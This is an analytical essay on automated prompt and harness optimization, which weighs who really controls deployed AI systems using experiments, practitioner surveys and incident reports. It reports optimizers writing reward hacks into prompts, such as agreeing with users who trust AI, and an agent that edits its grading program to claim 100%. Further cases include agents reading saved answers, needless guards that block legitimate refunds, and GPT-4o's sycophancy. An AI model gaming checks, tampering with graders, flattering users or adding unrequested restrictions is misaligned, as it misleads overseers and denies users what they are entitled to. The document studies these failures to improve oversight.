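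The models seem to have borrowed the rule from other board games, some of which restrict repeated positions. Three other patterns, which resemble no familiar rule, produced no false guards in 180 runs. The false guards also disappeared when the researchers added a sentence saying the list of rules was complete, or when they stopped telling the model it was looking at failed games.

Neutral instructions didn't help as much when the model worked in a loop. Wang and colleagues let models propose additions over four rounds and accepted any that didn't lower the score. The prompt displayed a perfect score every time. One of the 60 runs had the needless guard after the first round, and 11 had it by the fourth. The loop had no way to remove a guard once it was added. When the researchers gave the models a second look with no new information, they removed the guard 88% of the time.

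Wang and colleagues don't count this as reward hacking, because the guard didn't raise the score or make the player worse. Outside their game, a needless guard could do harm. Suppose some customers ask the retailer for the same refund twice, and the optimizer adds a rule against suspicious repeat claims in response. The rule might block people whose first request got lost. An engineer reading the harness would see a clear rule with a clear justification, and would have to read the conversations to find out that there had been no fraud.

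### Whether people can read the strategy in the prompt

The best experimental support for the optimists comes from Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They deliberately gave an optimizer flawed metrics, then checked whether the prompts it wrote gave the exploit away. They used the GEPA optimizer, with one frozen model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, doing the tasks, and three environments:

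- In a multiple-choice test, half the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the metric rewarded the hinted answer.
- In a chat task, users described far-fetched beliefs, such as that streetlights were watching them. The metric rewarded agreement if the user tended to trust AI, and a sensible answer if the user was skeptical.
- In a word puzzle, the model had to link two words through common phrases and criticize its own solution. The grader read the criticism, so an honest answer could lose points.

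The prompts that caused frequent hacking usually described the strategy openly. In the chat task, one prompt instructed the model to work out how much the user trusted AI, then either confirm the user's belief enthusiastically or explain kindly why it was wrong. When Biddulph and Carroll instead trained the same model's weights on the same rewards, the trained models also hacked, but their written reasoning mentioned the strategy less consistently. A prompt also applies to every conversation, unlike a model's reasoning, which covers only one.

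Biddulph and Carroll then had another model delete the instructions that caused the hacking. In all three environments, the flawed metric went down and a better measure of quality went up. They conclude that editing removes the hack and preserves the legitimate gains. In the chat task, for example, the edited prompt kept the advice to show empathy, explain the evidence and recommend professional help, and now applied it to every user.

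This supports the optimists' point that an engineer can find a bad instruction in a prompt and delete it. Long prompts needn't prevent this. Biddulph and Carroll could cut their prompts to less than half the length while keeping at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter versions described the hack just as often.

The result has important limits, though. Most runs explicitly told the optimizer to look for reward hacks and write them into the prompt, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. Companies won't normally give this instruction. It made almost no difference in the multiple-choice test, but without it, the chat task and the word puzzle each had only one run with frequent hacking. In that word-puzzle run, the monitor found the strategy in the prompt for 32% of the hacked answers, compared with 93% when the optimizer had been told to look for hacks. Both figures are far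 above the 1% for the trained models' reasoning, but a 32% detection rate would be a poor basis for approving a prompt.

The editor also needed to be told what to look for. In the word puzzle, the hacking rate fell from 47% to 25% when Biddulph and Carroll described the hack to the editor, but only to 43% when they gave it a general definition of hacking. The editor wasn't shown the users' messages, which asked for criticism, so an instruction to leave criticism out looked harmless. The general definition worked about as well as the specific description in the other two environments, where the bad instructions were more blatant.

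The retailer's refund line is closer to the word puzzle. A reader who doesn't know that customers with valid claims are giving up sees only polite advice. A similar problem remains in one of the edited puzzle prompts that Biddulph and Carroll print. The editor removed the instructions about criticism but kept a tip that ordinary word pairs such as "the car" score well, although the puzzle asks for set phrases such as "fast food".

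Biddulph and Carroll had a model do the editing in these experiments instead of a person, and argue that a person could do the same job. That is plausible for short prompts, but they didn't test how carefully someone with many prompts to approve would read them.

### Why readable text can still have surprising effects

In *Optimizing the Score*, Wahi distinguishes limits on a prompt's text from limits on a model's behavior. A company can cap the length of a prompt or the number of edits per round, but this doesn't guarantee a limit on how much the model's behavior changes, since a one-line instruction may change it a great deal and a long addition may barely change it. Choosing among finished answers does set such a limit. If a system generates 50 answers and returns the best-scoring one, no answer can become more than 50 times as likely as it was before.

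Wahi's argument is theoretical and includes no new experiments on models. Its main example of a hacked prompt is the boilerplate case from the earlier field report, so it isn't additional evidence. The field report also describes a model that graded each proposed edit by reading it. Six times, the model approved an edit that then made the system measurably worse, in one case lowering the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. An expert might have done better than the model, but Lin and colleagues' proposer was also bad at predicting which tasks its own edits would break.

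Reviewers sometimes can't tell from the wording alone whether an instruction is good. Wahi gives the example of a rule that limits the length of a contract. If the limit comes from professional standards, it will apply to new contracts too. If the optimizer inferred it from three failed test cases that all happened to exceed that length, it may not. The rule could be worded the same way in both cases, so a reviewer needs to know where the limit came from.

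Reading an optimized prompt also may not reveal a problem, because the prompt contains only what the optimizer had to add. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticized its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimizer did not have to discourage criticism, and a reader would have found nothing suspicious. Similarly, if a frozen model already tends to put off customers who ask for refunds, a prompt that relies on this tendency may not mention refunds.

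Biddulph and Carroll expect optimized harness code to be readable in the same way as optimized prompts, but they didn't test any harness code. Yu and colleagues' experiments offer some support, because the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumptions about bugs were written into its code, where a programmer who knew the search set could have spotted them.

Other evidence suggests that long harnesses will be harder to judge. The prompts that Biddulph and Carroll print are at most about 3,500 characters long, while one tool in Lin and colleagues' harness had 1,364 lines. The same code can also behave differently from task to task. One of Yu and colleagues' harnesses planned a workflow for each task and produced seven different workflows over 28 tasks. Yu and colleagues also compared 31 harnesses and found almost no correlation (0.03) between how much the code of two harnesses differed and how much their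 scores differed. Random variation in the scores may partly explain this, and an experienced programmer looks at more than the amount of changed text. But the result is a good reason not to approve an edit without careful review just because it is small.

All the hacks in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments were also simple enough for the model to carry out without intermediate reasoning. They expect prompts to be no easier to monitor than a model's own reasoning when an exploit takes many steps, as exploits in programming tasks often do. Their result therefore gives engineers good reason to read optimized prompts, which often state a hack explicitly. It gives much weaker support for concluding that a long harness is safe when a reviewer finds nothing wrong with it.

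### Remedies and the decisions they need

The most basic protection is to keep the optimizer away from whatever grades it. Yu and colleagues deliberately ran an agent without this protection, and it edited the grading program and reported 100% on everything. Their normal setup runs each evaluation in an isolated environment with no network access and restores any scoring file that has changed. Wahi had a similar problem when agents that could search the computer's files found saved answers from earlier runs and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. The same system scored 68.1% without file access.

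Protecting the grader prevents tampering, but the grader can still measure the wrong thing. The harness with the perfect security score had a protected grader throughout. A person still has to decide what the tests should measure and notice when they no longer do.

Teams can also keep some tasks away from the optimizer and test the winner on them. If the retailer's engineer has her refund test only in the search set, an optimizer may find a prompt that handles the simulated customer well but real customers badly. She should hold back enough other refund cases, with different products and different ways of asking. In Wahi's largest test set, an optimized prompt gained 11.1 points on the 81 cases used in the search and 10.5 points on 19 separate cases. Wahi regards this as good evidence of a general improvement, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more correct answers.

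Optimizing for several objectives at once helps when a team knows which things might conflict. A simple way is to average them, but then a large gain on one can hide a loss on another. Harmony Harness keeps several candidates with different priorities, and judges each by its largest weighted shortfall from the best values found so far:

shortfall(H) = the larger of w₁ × (best₁ − score₁) and w₂ × (best₂ − score₂)

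Suppose the retailer measures both the resolution rate and the share of valid refund claims that the assistant pays, and the best values so far are 78% and 90%. Prompt A resolves 78% of tickets and pays 60% of valid claims, while Prompt B resolves 70% and pays 66%. Prompt A has the higher average, 69 against 68. But with equal weights, A's largest gap from the best values is 30 points and B's is 24, so Harmony Harness would select B and keep working on refunds.

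On the unfamiliar bugs, Harmony Harness produced working, secure code for 66.7% of tasks, compared with 36.7% for the starting harness and 43.3% for Meta-Harness with the same two objectives. The shortfall rule doesn't explain all of the improvement. On the search set, the rule alone reached 63.3%, and the full system reached 76.7% after Yu and colleagues also separated general from benchmark-specific parts and let the harness plan each task individually. With those two additions but a weighted average instead of the shortfall rule, the system reached 70.0%.

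The fairest test of adding an objective compares Meta-Harness with and without security as a goal, and it suggests that adding the goal helps slightly. On security for unfamiliar bugs, Meta-Harness ended up about one task below the starting harness when it optimized only for working code, and about one task above when it optimized for security as well. A second benchmark, on building web applications, showed the same pattern with a slightly larger difference.

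People have to name the objectives and choose their weights, and any objective they leave out has no protection. When Yu and colleagues moved a harness to a third benchmark, it raised the share of secure solutions by 15.5 percentage points and lowered the share of functional ones by 2. Most banks would accept that trade-off, but a team writing throwaway prototypes might not. Setting a minimum for security instead of weighting it worked poorly as a search objective. Security rose only from 56.7% to 60.0%, because exceeding the minimum didn't improve a candidate's score. The retailer's refund test is also a minimum, so it can keep a bad prompt from shipping but won't steer the optimizer toward prompts that treat customers better than the test requires.

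Wahi's main remedy is to let simple, fixed rules overrule the model that grades the edits. A program rejects any edit that, for example, breaks the output format, adds too many examples or tells the system to search through files. The system also undoes any edit that lowers the measured pass rate. Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds, though this includes the placeholder prompt, which Wahi says a person caught. Someone has to think of each rule in advance, and an edit that causes the same problem in wording the rules don't cover will get through.

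Wahi rewrote the model judge's instructions four times, with clearer definitions and stricter rules, but its agreement with the reference ratings didn't improve. Agreement rose from 23 of 54 code collections to 28 when Wahi made the judge write its reasons before its score. Most of the reference ratings came from another model that Wahi had calibrated against human experts, so the gain only partly reflects better agreement with people.

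An easier safeguard came from an accident. One of the 47 contract cases had a faulty answer key that required the system to report an ordinary period as a serious violation. No honest reading would produce that answer, so agents that passed the case had clearly seen the key. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose. They help only if somebody investigates a perfect score, even though the rest of the team may be ready to celebrate it.

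To prevent needless guards, Wang and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a new guard only if the proposer can point to a confirmed failure that the guard prevents. Under this rule, none of 60 runs added the false guard, and all 60 still adopted the real fixes. The researchers also gave the proposer a record of how much each guard had helped, so that it could remove the useless ones. It removed them when the record was accurate, but it removed useful guards just as readily when the record was wrong.

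In the board game, a program can determine with certainty whether a failure occurred. The retailer's tickets don't show this, so before anyone can apply Wang and colleagues' rule to them, someone has to decide that a customer with a valid claim who stops writing counts as a failure, and then find out how many there are.

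## Surveys and field reports on who configures deployed systems

Companies rarely disclose who decides what counts as a failure, or who writes the prompts based on those decisions. The available evidence comes from a few surveys and engineers' accounts of their own work.

### Who writes the prompts

The most direct measurement is *Measuring Agents in Production*, a study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) of people who build agents, systems in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. They interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025, and received 306 valid responses to an online survey. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot.

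Every question was optional, and 53 of those respondents said how they construct their system prompts. Of these, 34% write them by hand, 45% write them by hand with a model's help, and only 9% use an optimizer such as DSPy. One of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automated optimization.

The teams said they wanted methods that they could control and interpret and that let them make changes quickly. Pan and colleagues guess that optimizers may also bring extra engineering work. Their data also fit another explanation, that many teams lacked the tests an optimizer requires. An optimizer needs tasks it can score, and 15 of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring instead. Those teams would have to build a set of scorable tasks before they could run an optimizer, whatever they thought about control. If missing tests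 are the main obstacle, optimizers will spread as companies write more tests.

Nine percent of 53 is five people. Even if the sample were random, that result would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 20%. The sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through events and an online course at Berkeley and through their own professional networks. Two of them, Lakshya Agrawal and Matei Zaharia, helped create GEPA and DSPy, so a sample skewed toward their contacts probably includes too many users of optimizers. I would therefore be surprised if many companies were using optimizers for their system prompts in 2025.

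The last interviews took place in November 2025, before the experiments with whole harnesses. Lee and colleagues say that automated harness search became practical only around early 2026. When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research projects, they found somewhat more use of optimizers and of prompts that agents write entirely by themselves. They take this as a sign that companies experiment with these methods but prefer manual prompts in production. It could also mean that products would adopt the methods a year later, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

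The 45% who write prompts with a model's help are the hardest group to interpret. An engineer in this group who drafts every rule and asks a model to fix the grammar has decided how the assistant treats customers. But the group also includes engineers who ask for "a good support prompt" and paste in the result, and they may have decided almost nothing.

Writing a prompt by hand doesn't guarantee that anyone understands it, either. About half of the 33 respondents who gave a length had prompts under 500 tokens, but four had prompts of more than 10,000. According to the interviews, long prompts often grow over time as teams add exceptions, policies and safeguards. The tracing condition requires a person who can say how all the lines of a prompt work together, and there may be no such person if six people have extended it over two years.

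### What the figures on human involvement count

Optimists might cite two other figures from Pan and colleagues' summary: 74% of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation", and 68% carry out at most ten steps before a human intervenes.

The 74% is the share of 31 respondents who selected at least one human method from a list of checks that gave them confidence in the system's output. Respondents could select several methods, and 52% also use a model as a judge. The human methods include expert review and users checking an agent's citations. In many of the interviewed companies, a specialist who receives the agent's work checks it, such as an engineer who reads a proposed repair before carrying it out. This can prevent a bad repair, but it gives the specialist no say in later changes to the agent's prompt unless someone collects the corrections and acts on them.

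The figure on steps has even less to do with the engineer's role. Respondents reported how many steps the system can take before it needs input from its *user*, meaning whoever the system serves. The retailer's assistant would look tightly supervised by this measure because it waits for the customer after every message, and even a customer who reads the line about refunds and gives up would count as the human in the loop.

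Still, the interviews show that engineers chose these limits deliberately. Sixteen of the 20 teams had set the order of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan its own work. Several let their agents read company systems but not change them. In one company, an agent that investigates outages writes a report and leaves the repair to an engineer. Allowing the same agent to make repairs would have produced a very different system, so this is a clear case of counterfactual influence. But this influence is over the agent's permissions, and the optimists' claim also covers the continuing work of adaptation.

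### Surveys from 2026

No later survey has repeated the question about prompts. The nearest in size is Notion, Amplify and Vercel's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, which collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. Eighty percent of respondents said they use prompting to adapt a model's behavior, compared with 26% who fine-tune models (train them further). That supports the assumption that most adaptation happens without changing the model itself. But the survey doesn't report whether a person or a program writes the prompts.

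The survey shows that companies have relaxed some of the limits they kept in 2025. Among respondents who use agents, 90% let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Most of those who do still require a human in the loop, but 25% of agent users allow full autonomy. The people who configure the systems have also changed. Seventeen percent of respondents said colleagues who aren't developers regularly ship full customer-facing features. A support manager who can change an AI assistant herself may know much more than an engineer about refunds but much less about testing.

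*What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025) reports that 88% of teams use "automated methods for improving context", which seems to contradict the 9%, but I wouldn't read it as evidence that software writes their prompts. Tunguz, an investor, doesn't give the wording of the question, and the accompanying chart groups prompt optimization with ablations (removing one part at a time to see what it contributes) and even manual work. A team that runs a script to compare two handwritten prompts might well count, so the 88% could reflect widespread automated testing of prompts.

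Interviews give a better sense of how the work is changing. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews, held between February and May 2026, with 20 people at 12 organizations who build agents for software engineering. Eighteen of them use such agents in their daily work. One interviewee had written no code for six months but had submitted, by their own estimate, more than 100,000 lines in that time. Another described a job that includes "auto-harness" work, so at least one of these teams had begun to automate harness improvement.

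The interviewees said their effort had shifted to evaluation and to reviewing what agents produce. Teams increasingly write the evaluation first and use it to guide every later change. This supports the optimists in one respect, since a person's decisions have the most effect in the evaluation. Writing the evaluation first also removes the obstacle that may have kept optimizers out of the companies in the 2025 interviews, because a team with a trustworthy automatic test for each feature has most of what an optimizer needs.

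But 18 of the 20 interviewees said they had no reliable way to tell whether an agent's output was good. Tests written for an older purpose became the standard because they already existed, and they sometimes rejected solutions that were better than the expected one. One interviewee said developers optimize so hard for public benchmarks that a new one stops being useful within about three months. Lyu and colleagues then surveyed 80 other practitioners, who mostly agreed with the findings, but people tend to agree with plausible statements when asked to rate them.

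The interviews also support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about tacit knowledge. An engineer who doesn't understand an odd piece of code asks the colleague who wrote it, but as one interviewee put it, "the model has no way to ask". This limitation comes at least partly from how companies set these agents up, since a harness could let an agent message the colleague.

### Agents that run the experiments at Meta

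Surveys record what people say they do in general. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes one project in enough detail to show which decisions stayed with engineers. The project improves the model that ranks search suggestions on a large platform at Meta, and every experiment trains a new version of that model rather than adapting a frozen one. The engineers handed over nearly all the work between setting the goal and deciding on the release.

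In each round, Claude Opus 4.8 searches the existing code and the research literature for ideas, then chooses seven changes and writes the code for each. The system trains the seven resulting rankers in parallel, which typically takes three and a half hours. It keeps a change if the ranker's score improves by more than a fixed threshold, set to screen out random variation between training runs. Over 31 days, the agents completed 1,097 experiments and kept 325 changes, without a person approving each one.

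Engineers steered by editing what the agents would read at the start of the next round, and the loop kept running while they did so. Li and colleagues give four examples from the two versions of the system they built:

- They suggested ideas when progress stalled, such as a particular kind of network for representing content.
- They added failed directions to a list of things not to try. An early version had spent eight experiments adjusting the training algorithm's settings, all without success, before a person sent it elsewhere.
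- They replaced the objective. The early version rewarded better predictions of clicks, and it earned much of that reward on easy cases in which people were obviously going straight to a known destination. Its improvements didn't reliably carry over to real use.
- They tightened the limits on training so that the resulting models would be practical to deploy.

The third intervention probably mattered most. The new objective was a weighted sum of two prediction errors, one for clicks and one for what people did afterward:

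error = 0.3 × click error + 0.7 × downstream error

The engineers chose these weights because, in earlier experiments, better predictions of later behavior had coincided with better results for real users. Suppose an agent proposes a change that lowers the downstream error by 0.002 and raises the click error by the same amount. The total falls by 0.0008, more than the threshold of 0.0005, so the system keeps the change. With the weights reversed, the total would rise by 0.0008 and the system would reject the change. Different weights would therefore have produced a different ranker, even if the engineer who chose them never read or wrote any of its code.

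Releasing the new ranker also required a real decision. In an A/B test, it increased the number of searches by 0.23%, give or take 0.15 points, but the suggestions took measurably longer to appear. The agents' objective didn't include speed, so nothing prompted them to report the delay. Meta found it because the A/B test tracked speed as a safeguard, and accepted it in exchange for the extra searches, though another company might not have. More searching may also not be what users want, since a person who doesn't find something may search again. Later engagement moved in a favorable direction, which is mildly reassuring.

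Li and colleagues conclude that the engineer's job changes from carrying out hypotheses to directing research, and that this takes more expertise. That seems right for the people who chose the objective. The paper offers less evidence that engineers understood the changes. An engineer reviewed the accumulated changes for coherence before the online test, but the paper gives no example of that review stopping anything. The team also ran no comparison without the interventions, so we can't say how much of the improvement depended on them. Some of the best ideas were ones the team had never tried, which is hard to reconcile with the view that human judgment is indispensable for proposing changes.

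### Nubank's support assistants

Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, divided the work in nearly the opposite way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes assistants that help customers with problems such as a bank card that hasn't arrived. People revise the assistants' prompts, and the company used an optimizer, GEPA, only on the prompts of the model judges that grade the assistants.

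The assistants' instructions come largely from procedures Nubank had already written for its human staff. Specialists in each subject maintain the instructions in separate parts, so they can change one step without rewriting the whole prompt. When a judge flags a failure, such as the assistant not verifying an address, the team finds the part that caused it, corrects it and tests again.

To build the judges, three operations analysts graded each example conversation and explained their grades in writing. The majority decided the correct answer. GEPA then used the grades and explanations to rewrite the judges' instructions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the analysts on conversations that GEPA hadn't used.

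| What the judge checks | Always giving the more common answer | Short handwritten prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Whether the assistant collected the address | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Whether it checked the delivery data | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Whether the reply was concise | 51% | 74% | 77% |

The optimized prompts did better every time, but the handwritten ones were brief starting points, not an expert's best effort. Some of the test sets were also tiny. Nubank held back 27 of its 90 graded conversations for the address check. The optimized judge was right on 24 of these, and a judge that always gave the same answer would have been right on 21.

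These judges partly determine what customers see, because Nubank used their scores to drop unpromising versions of an assistant before any A/B test. The A/B test may catch a bad version that a judge wrongly passes, but nobody finds out when a judge wrongly rejects a good one, because that version never reaches a customer. Such mistakes are likely, since the judge of delivery data still disagreed with the analysts on 27% of conversations. However, the versions that failed fewer of the judges' checks tended to get better ratings from customers.

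The best version of the card-delivery assistant scored 37 percentage points higher on customer satisfaction than the first, and the share of customers who resolved their problem without a human agent was 29 points higher. The first version could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person, while later versions could track the delivery and send a new card. Much of the improvement presumably came from these tools, and a person had to decide that software could be trusted to reissue a bank card.

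People also had to choose between the two measures, which can conflict. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can improve its assistant's ratings by sending every difficult or angry customer to human staff, but then fewer customers serve themselves. Tracking both measures gives Nubank only partial protection against the retailer's mistake, because a customer who gives up mid-conversation may not answer a survey.

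Replacing the model created a different kind of work. When Nubank's team moved its card-delivery assistant from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the assistant stopped looking up customers' information before replying, because the newer model followed instructions more literally and had not been instructed to do the lookup. The team fixed this by adding one instruction. Nubank knew it was changing models, but several of the people Lyu and colleagues interviewed described provider updates that altered an agent's behavior when their own team had changed nothing. A company that rents its model may therefore find that the service changes even if each version of the model is frozen.

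### Criteria that change during grading

Nubank's judge for the address check began with about 12 lines of instructions. It was supposed to fail an assistant that didn't collect a full address before sending a replacement card. Grading real conversations revealed three gaps in the instructions. They didn't say what to do when a conversation wasn't about replacement cards, which was often the case, or when a customer just confirmed the address on file, and they didn't define the "extra detail" that the assistant was meant to request. The optimized prompt has about 80 lines and covers all three. For example, an apartment number counts as an extra detail, but saying whether the address is residential does not.

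Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this pattern criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study of nine practitioners who used a tool for building model judges. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also find out what their criteria are by grading outputs. The accounts from 2026 suggest that the problem has persisted even though models have improved enormously, but none of them set out to test whether more capable judges reduce it or measured how often it happens. An agent had to supply Meta's engineers with better click predictions before they discovered that they didn't want these for their own sake. A more capable judge wouldn't have helped them, since the judge was doing what they had asked.

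The proposal that people should set the goal and leave the rest to software has a problem if people learn what they want by reading outputs. A goal set before the search begins is then a first draft, and the software will optimize for it through several hundred candidates. The retailer's engineer, for instance, could have graded 50 closed tickets and discovered that some customers give up.

Nubank's graders needed only a modest effort. The five sets of graded examples for the card-delivery assistant contain 2,130 items in total, and Gupta and colleagues say that a few hundred good labels are enough for one judge. Three analysts influenced how the assistant treats a very large number of customers. But the optimizer wrote the final rules, which may settle some questions that the analysts never discussed. As with the hiring judge at LinkedIn, somebody should read the new instructions to see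 whether they match what the graders meant, which is feasible with an 80-line prompt.

### Why shares of code don't measure control

According to Lyu and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that the figure was over 90% by September. Google DeepMind's situation seems different. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

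The two figures are compatible because they count different things. Suppose the retailer's engineer tells a coding agent to add her refund test, and the agent writes all 200 lines. One company could count that change as entirely written by AI, and the other could count it as entirely steered by a human.

Neither count measures whether the person made a difference. The engineer's instruction takes one sentence, and it stops the 78% prompt from shipping. A colleague who corrects two spelling mistakes in that prompt and approves it under the rule that the top scorer ships also contributes to a change, but has no counterfactual influence. A share of code also gives every line equal weight, so a thousand lines of routine code outweigh the one line that sets the release rule. Even a figure of 88% does not show what the other 12% of changes do.

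A more informative record would list each time someone rejected or changed the top-scoring version, why they did so, and what shipped instead. It would still miss some human influence. Meta's four interventions redirected the search rather than rejecting its top result, and a well-chosen test keeps bad candidates from scoring best, so engineers have nothing to reject. If a company's record had no entries for a year, the company would have to find out whether its tests were excellent or its engineers had stopped checking the results.

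## Incident reports on three changes that went wrong

Companies rarely publish records of the versions their staff rejected, but they sometimes explain a release they had to withdraw. OpenAI did so for ChatGPT in April 2025, xAI for Grok in July 2025, and Anthropic for Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Each company had reasons to present its conduct well, but the accounts are unusually specific about what changed and which checks the changes passed.

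### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users talked to. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This update changed the model's weights rather than adapting a frozen model. It is still relevant because a company faces much the same decision when it considers releasing a new prompt.

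Engineers had combined several changes that each looked good alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. They had also added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. According to a passage quoted in ziyunli's notes on the article, engineers kept relying on such signals in later updates because users liked the results, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

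Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the release from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. A version they called HH clearly won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day, a measure that had become important to the product team. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written principles discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

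OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each candidate before launch, which it called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. Accounts differ on how specific the objection was. OpenAI writes that some testers found the behavior slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion happened outside the formal tests. The difference matters because a manager can investigate a specific complaint, for instance by running fifty conversations in which the user is wrong, but can do much less with general unease.

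OpenAI's leaders considered holding the update back based only on what the testers said, but launched it because users in the trial had liked it. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, thinks many researchers would have done the same. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he says they tend to trust measurements over intuition, and that hundreds of good measurements can make the evidence look complete.

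But the A/B test was less independent than it looked, because training had rewarded the model for pleasing users and the test then measured whether users were pleased. The testers judged HH by a different standard, so their objections contained information missing from the metrics.

OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately after the release. When one of them jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the business had potential. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to act. Its engineers changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. This was quicker than replacing the model's weights; they began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

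Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG, the version the company restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding. After the rollback, hundreds of millions of people were therefore still using a model that OpenAI considered too sycophantic.

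Some people suspected OpenAI of making ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep users coming back. Lambert disagrees. He says the people who train models' behavior at the leading laboratories told him they weren't thinking about user retention. Retention may still have been a factor in the launch, because the product managers who watched the return rate may not have been among the people he spoke to.

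### Grok, July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to posts on the social network X when users tag it. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI later published its own explanation, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces in full. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, someone changed a piece of code that feeds the bot, and the change added a set of old instructions to what Grok received. xAI says the underlying model played no part. It traced the behavior to three of the instructions. One encouraged Grok to be blunt and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another asked it to reflect the tone and context of a post in its response. The third asked it to reply like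 a human and keep the conversation engaging.

None of these lines is an instruction to produce hate speech. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its other values, so it joined in when a thread was full of extremist posts. People had written the whole text, and it took less than a minute to read, but its effect depended on which threads Grok would answer. xAI's engineers identified the responsible lines through ablations and other experiments.

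xAI says it normally tests a new model separately before release and then tests the whole bot, including how its prompt performs with the kinds of people who post on X. It gives no test results for this update. The old instructions came from code outside Grok's normal prompt, so the tests may not have included them, and anyone who reviewed the prompt may have read a different text from the one Grok received that night.

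xAI's explanation also leaves some things out. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting, which mirroring users' tone can't easily explain. And xAI had just changed Grok's public prompt on purpose. Musk announced on July 4 that Grok had improved "significantly". Over that weekend, PolitiFact reports, xAI instructed the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. eWeek adds that xAI changed the prompt several times between Sunday and Tuesday, and later deleted the second instruction. The old lines that xAI blames pursue much the same aim as the new ones. Without the results of xAI's ablations, outsiders can't tell how much each set contributed.

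The known objections came from outside the company. People commenting on GitHub, where xAI publishes Grok's prompts, had criticized the new instructions. X users and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, complained about the posts, according to Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025). xAI says its staff noticed the problem on the morning of July 8. They switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change. Then they deleted the old instructions and tested the bot again on simulations of the threads that had triggered the problem.

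Musk had tried to fix Grok himself by changing its prompt. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which he says he spent several hours on it and found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He owned the company and had full authority over the prompt, but he could not get the behavior he wanted just by rewriting it.

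### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* comes closest to the retailer's situation. It describes three changes that people made to Claude Code's harness while the models' weights stayed the same.

The first change was to Claude Code's default reasoning effort. At the high setting, Claude Code sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, as the tests had indicated, but they and Anthropic disagreed about whether the speed was worth it. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users left it on medium. Someone looking only at usage data might have concluded that they were satisfied, but Anthropic gave more weight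 to the complaints and restored the higher default on April 7.

The second change contained a coding mistake. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic wanted to clear Claude's older reasoning once, to make resuming faster and cheaper. But the code it shipped on March 26 cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools strangely. Sessions probably also consumed users' allowances faster, because the system could no longer reuse text it had already processed.

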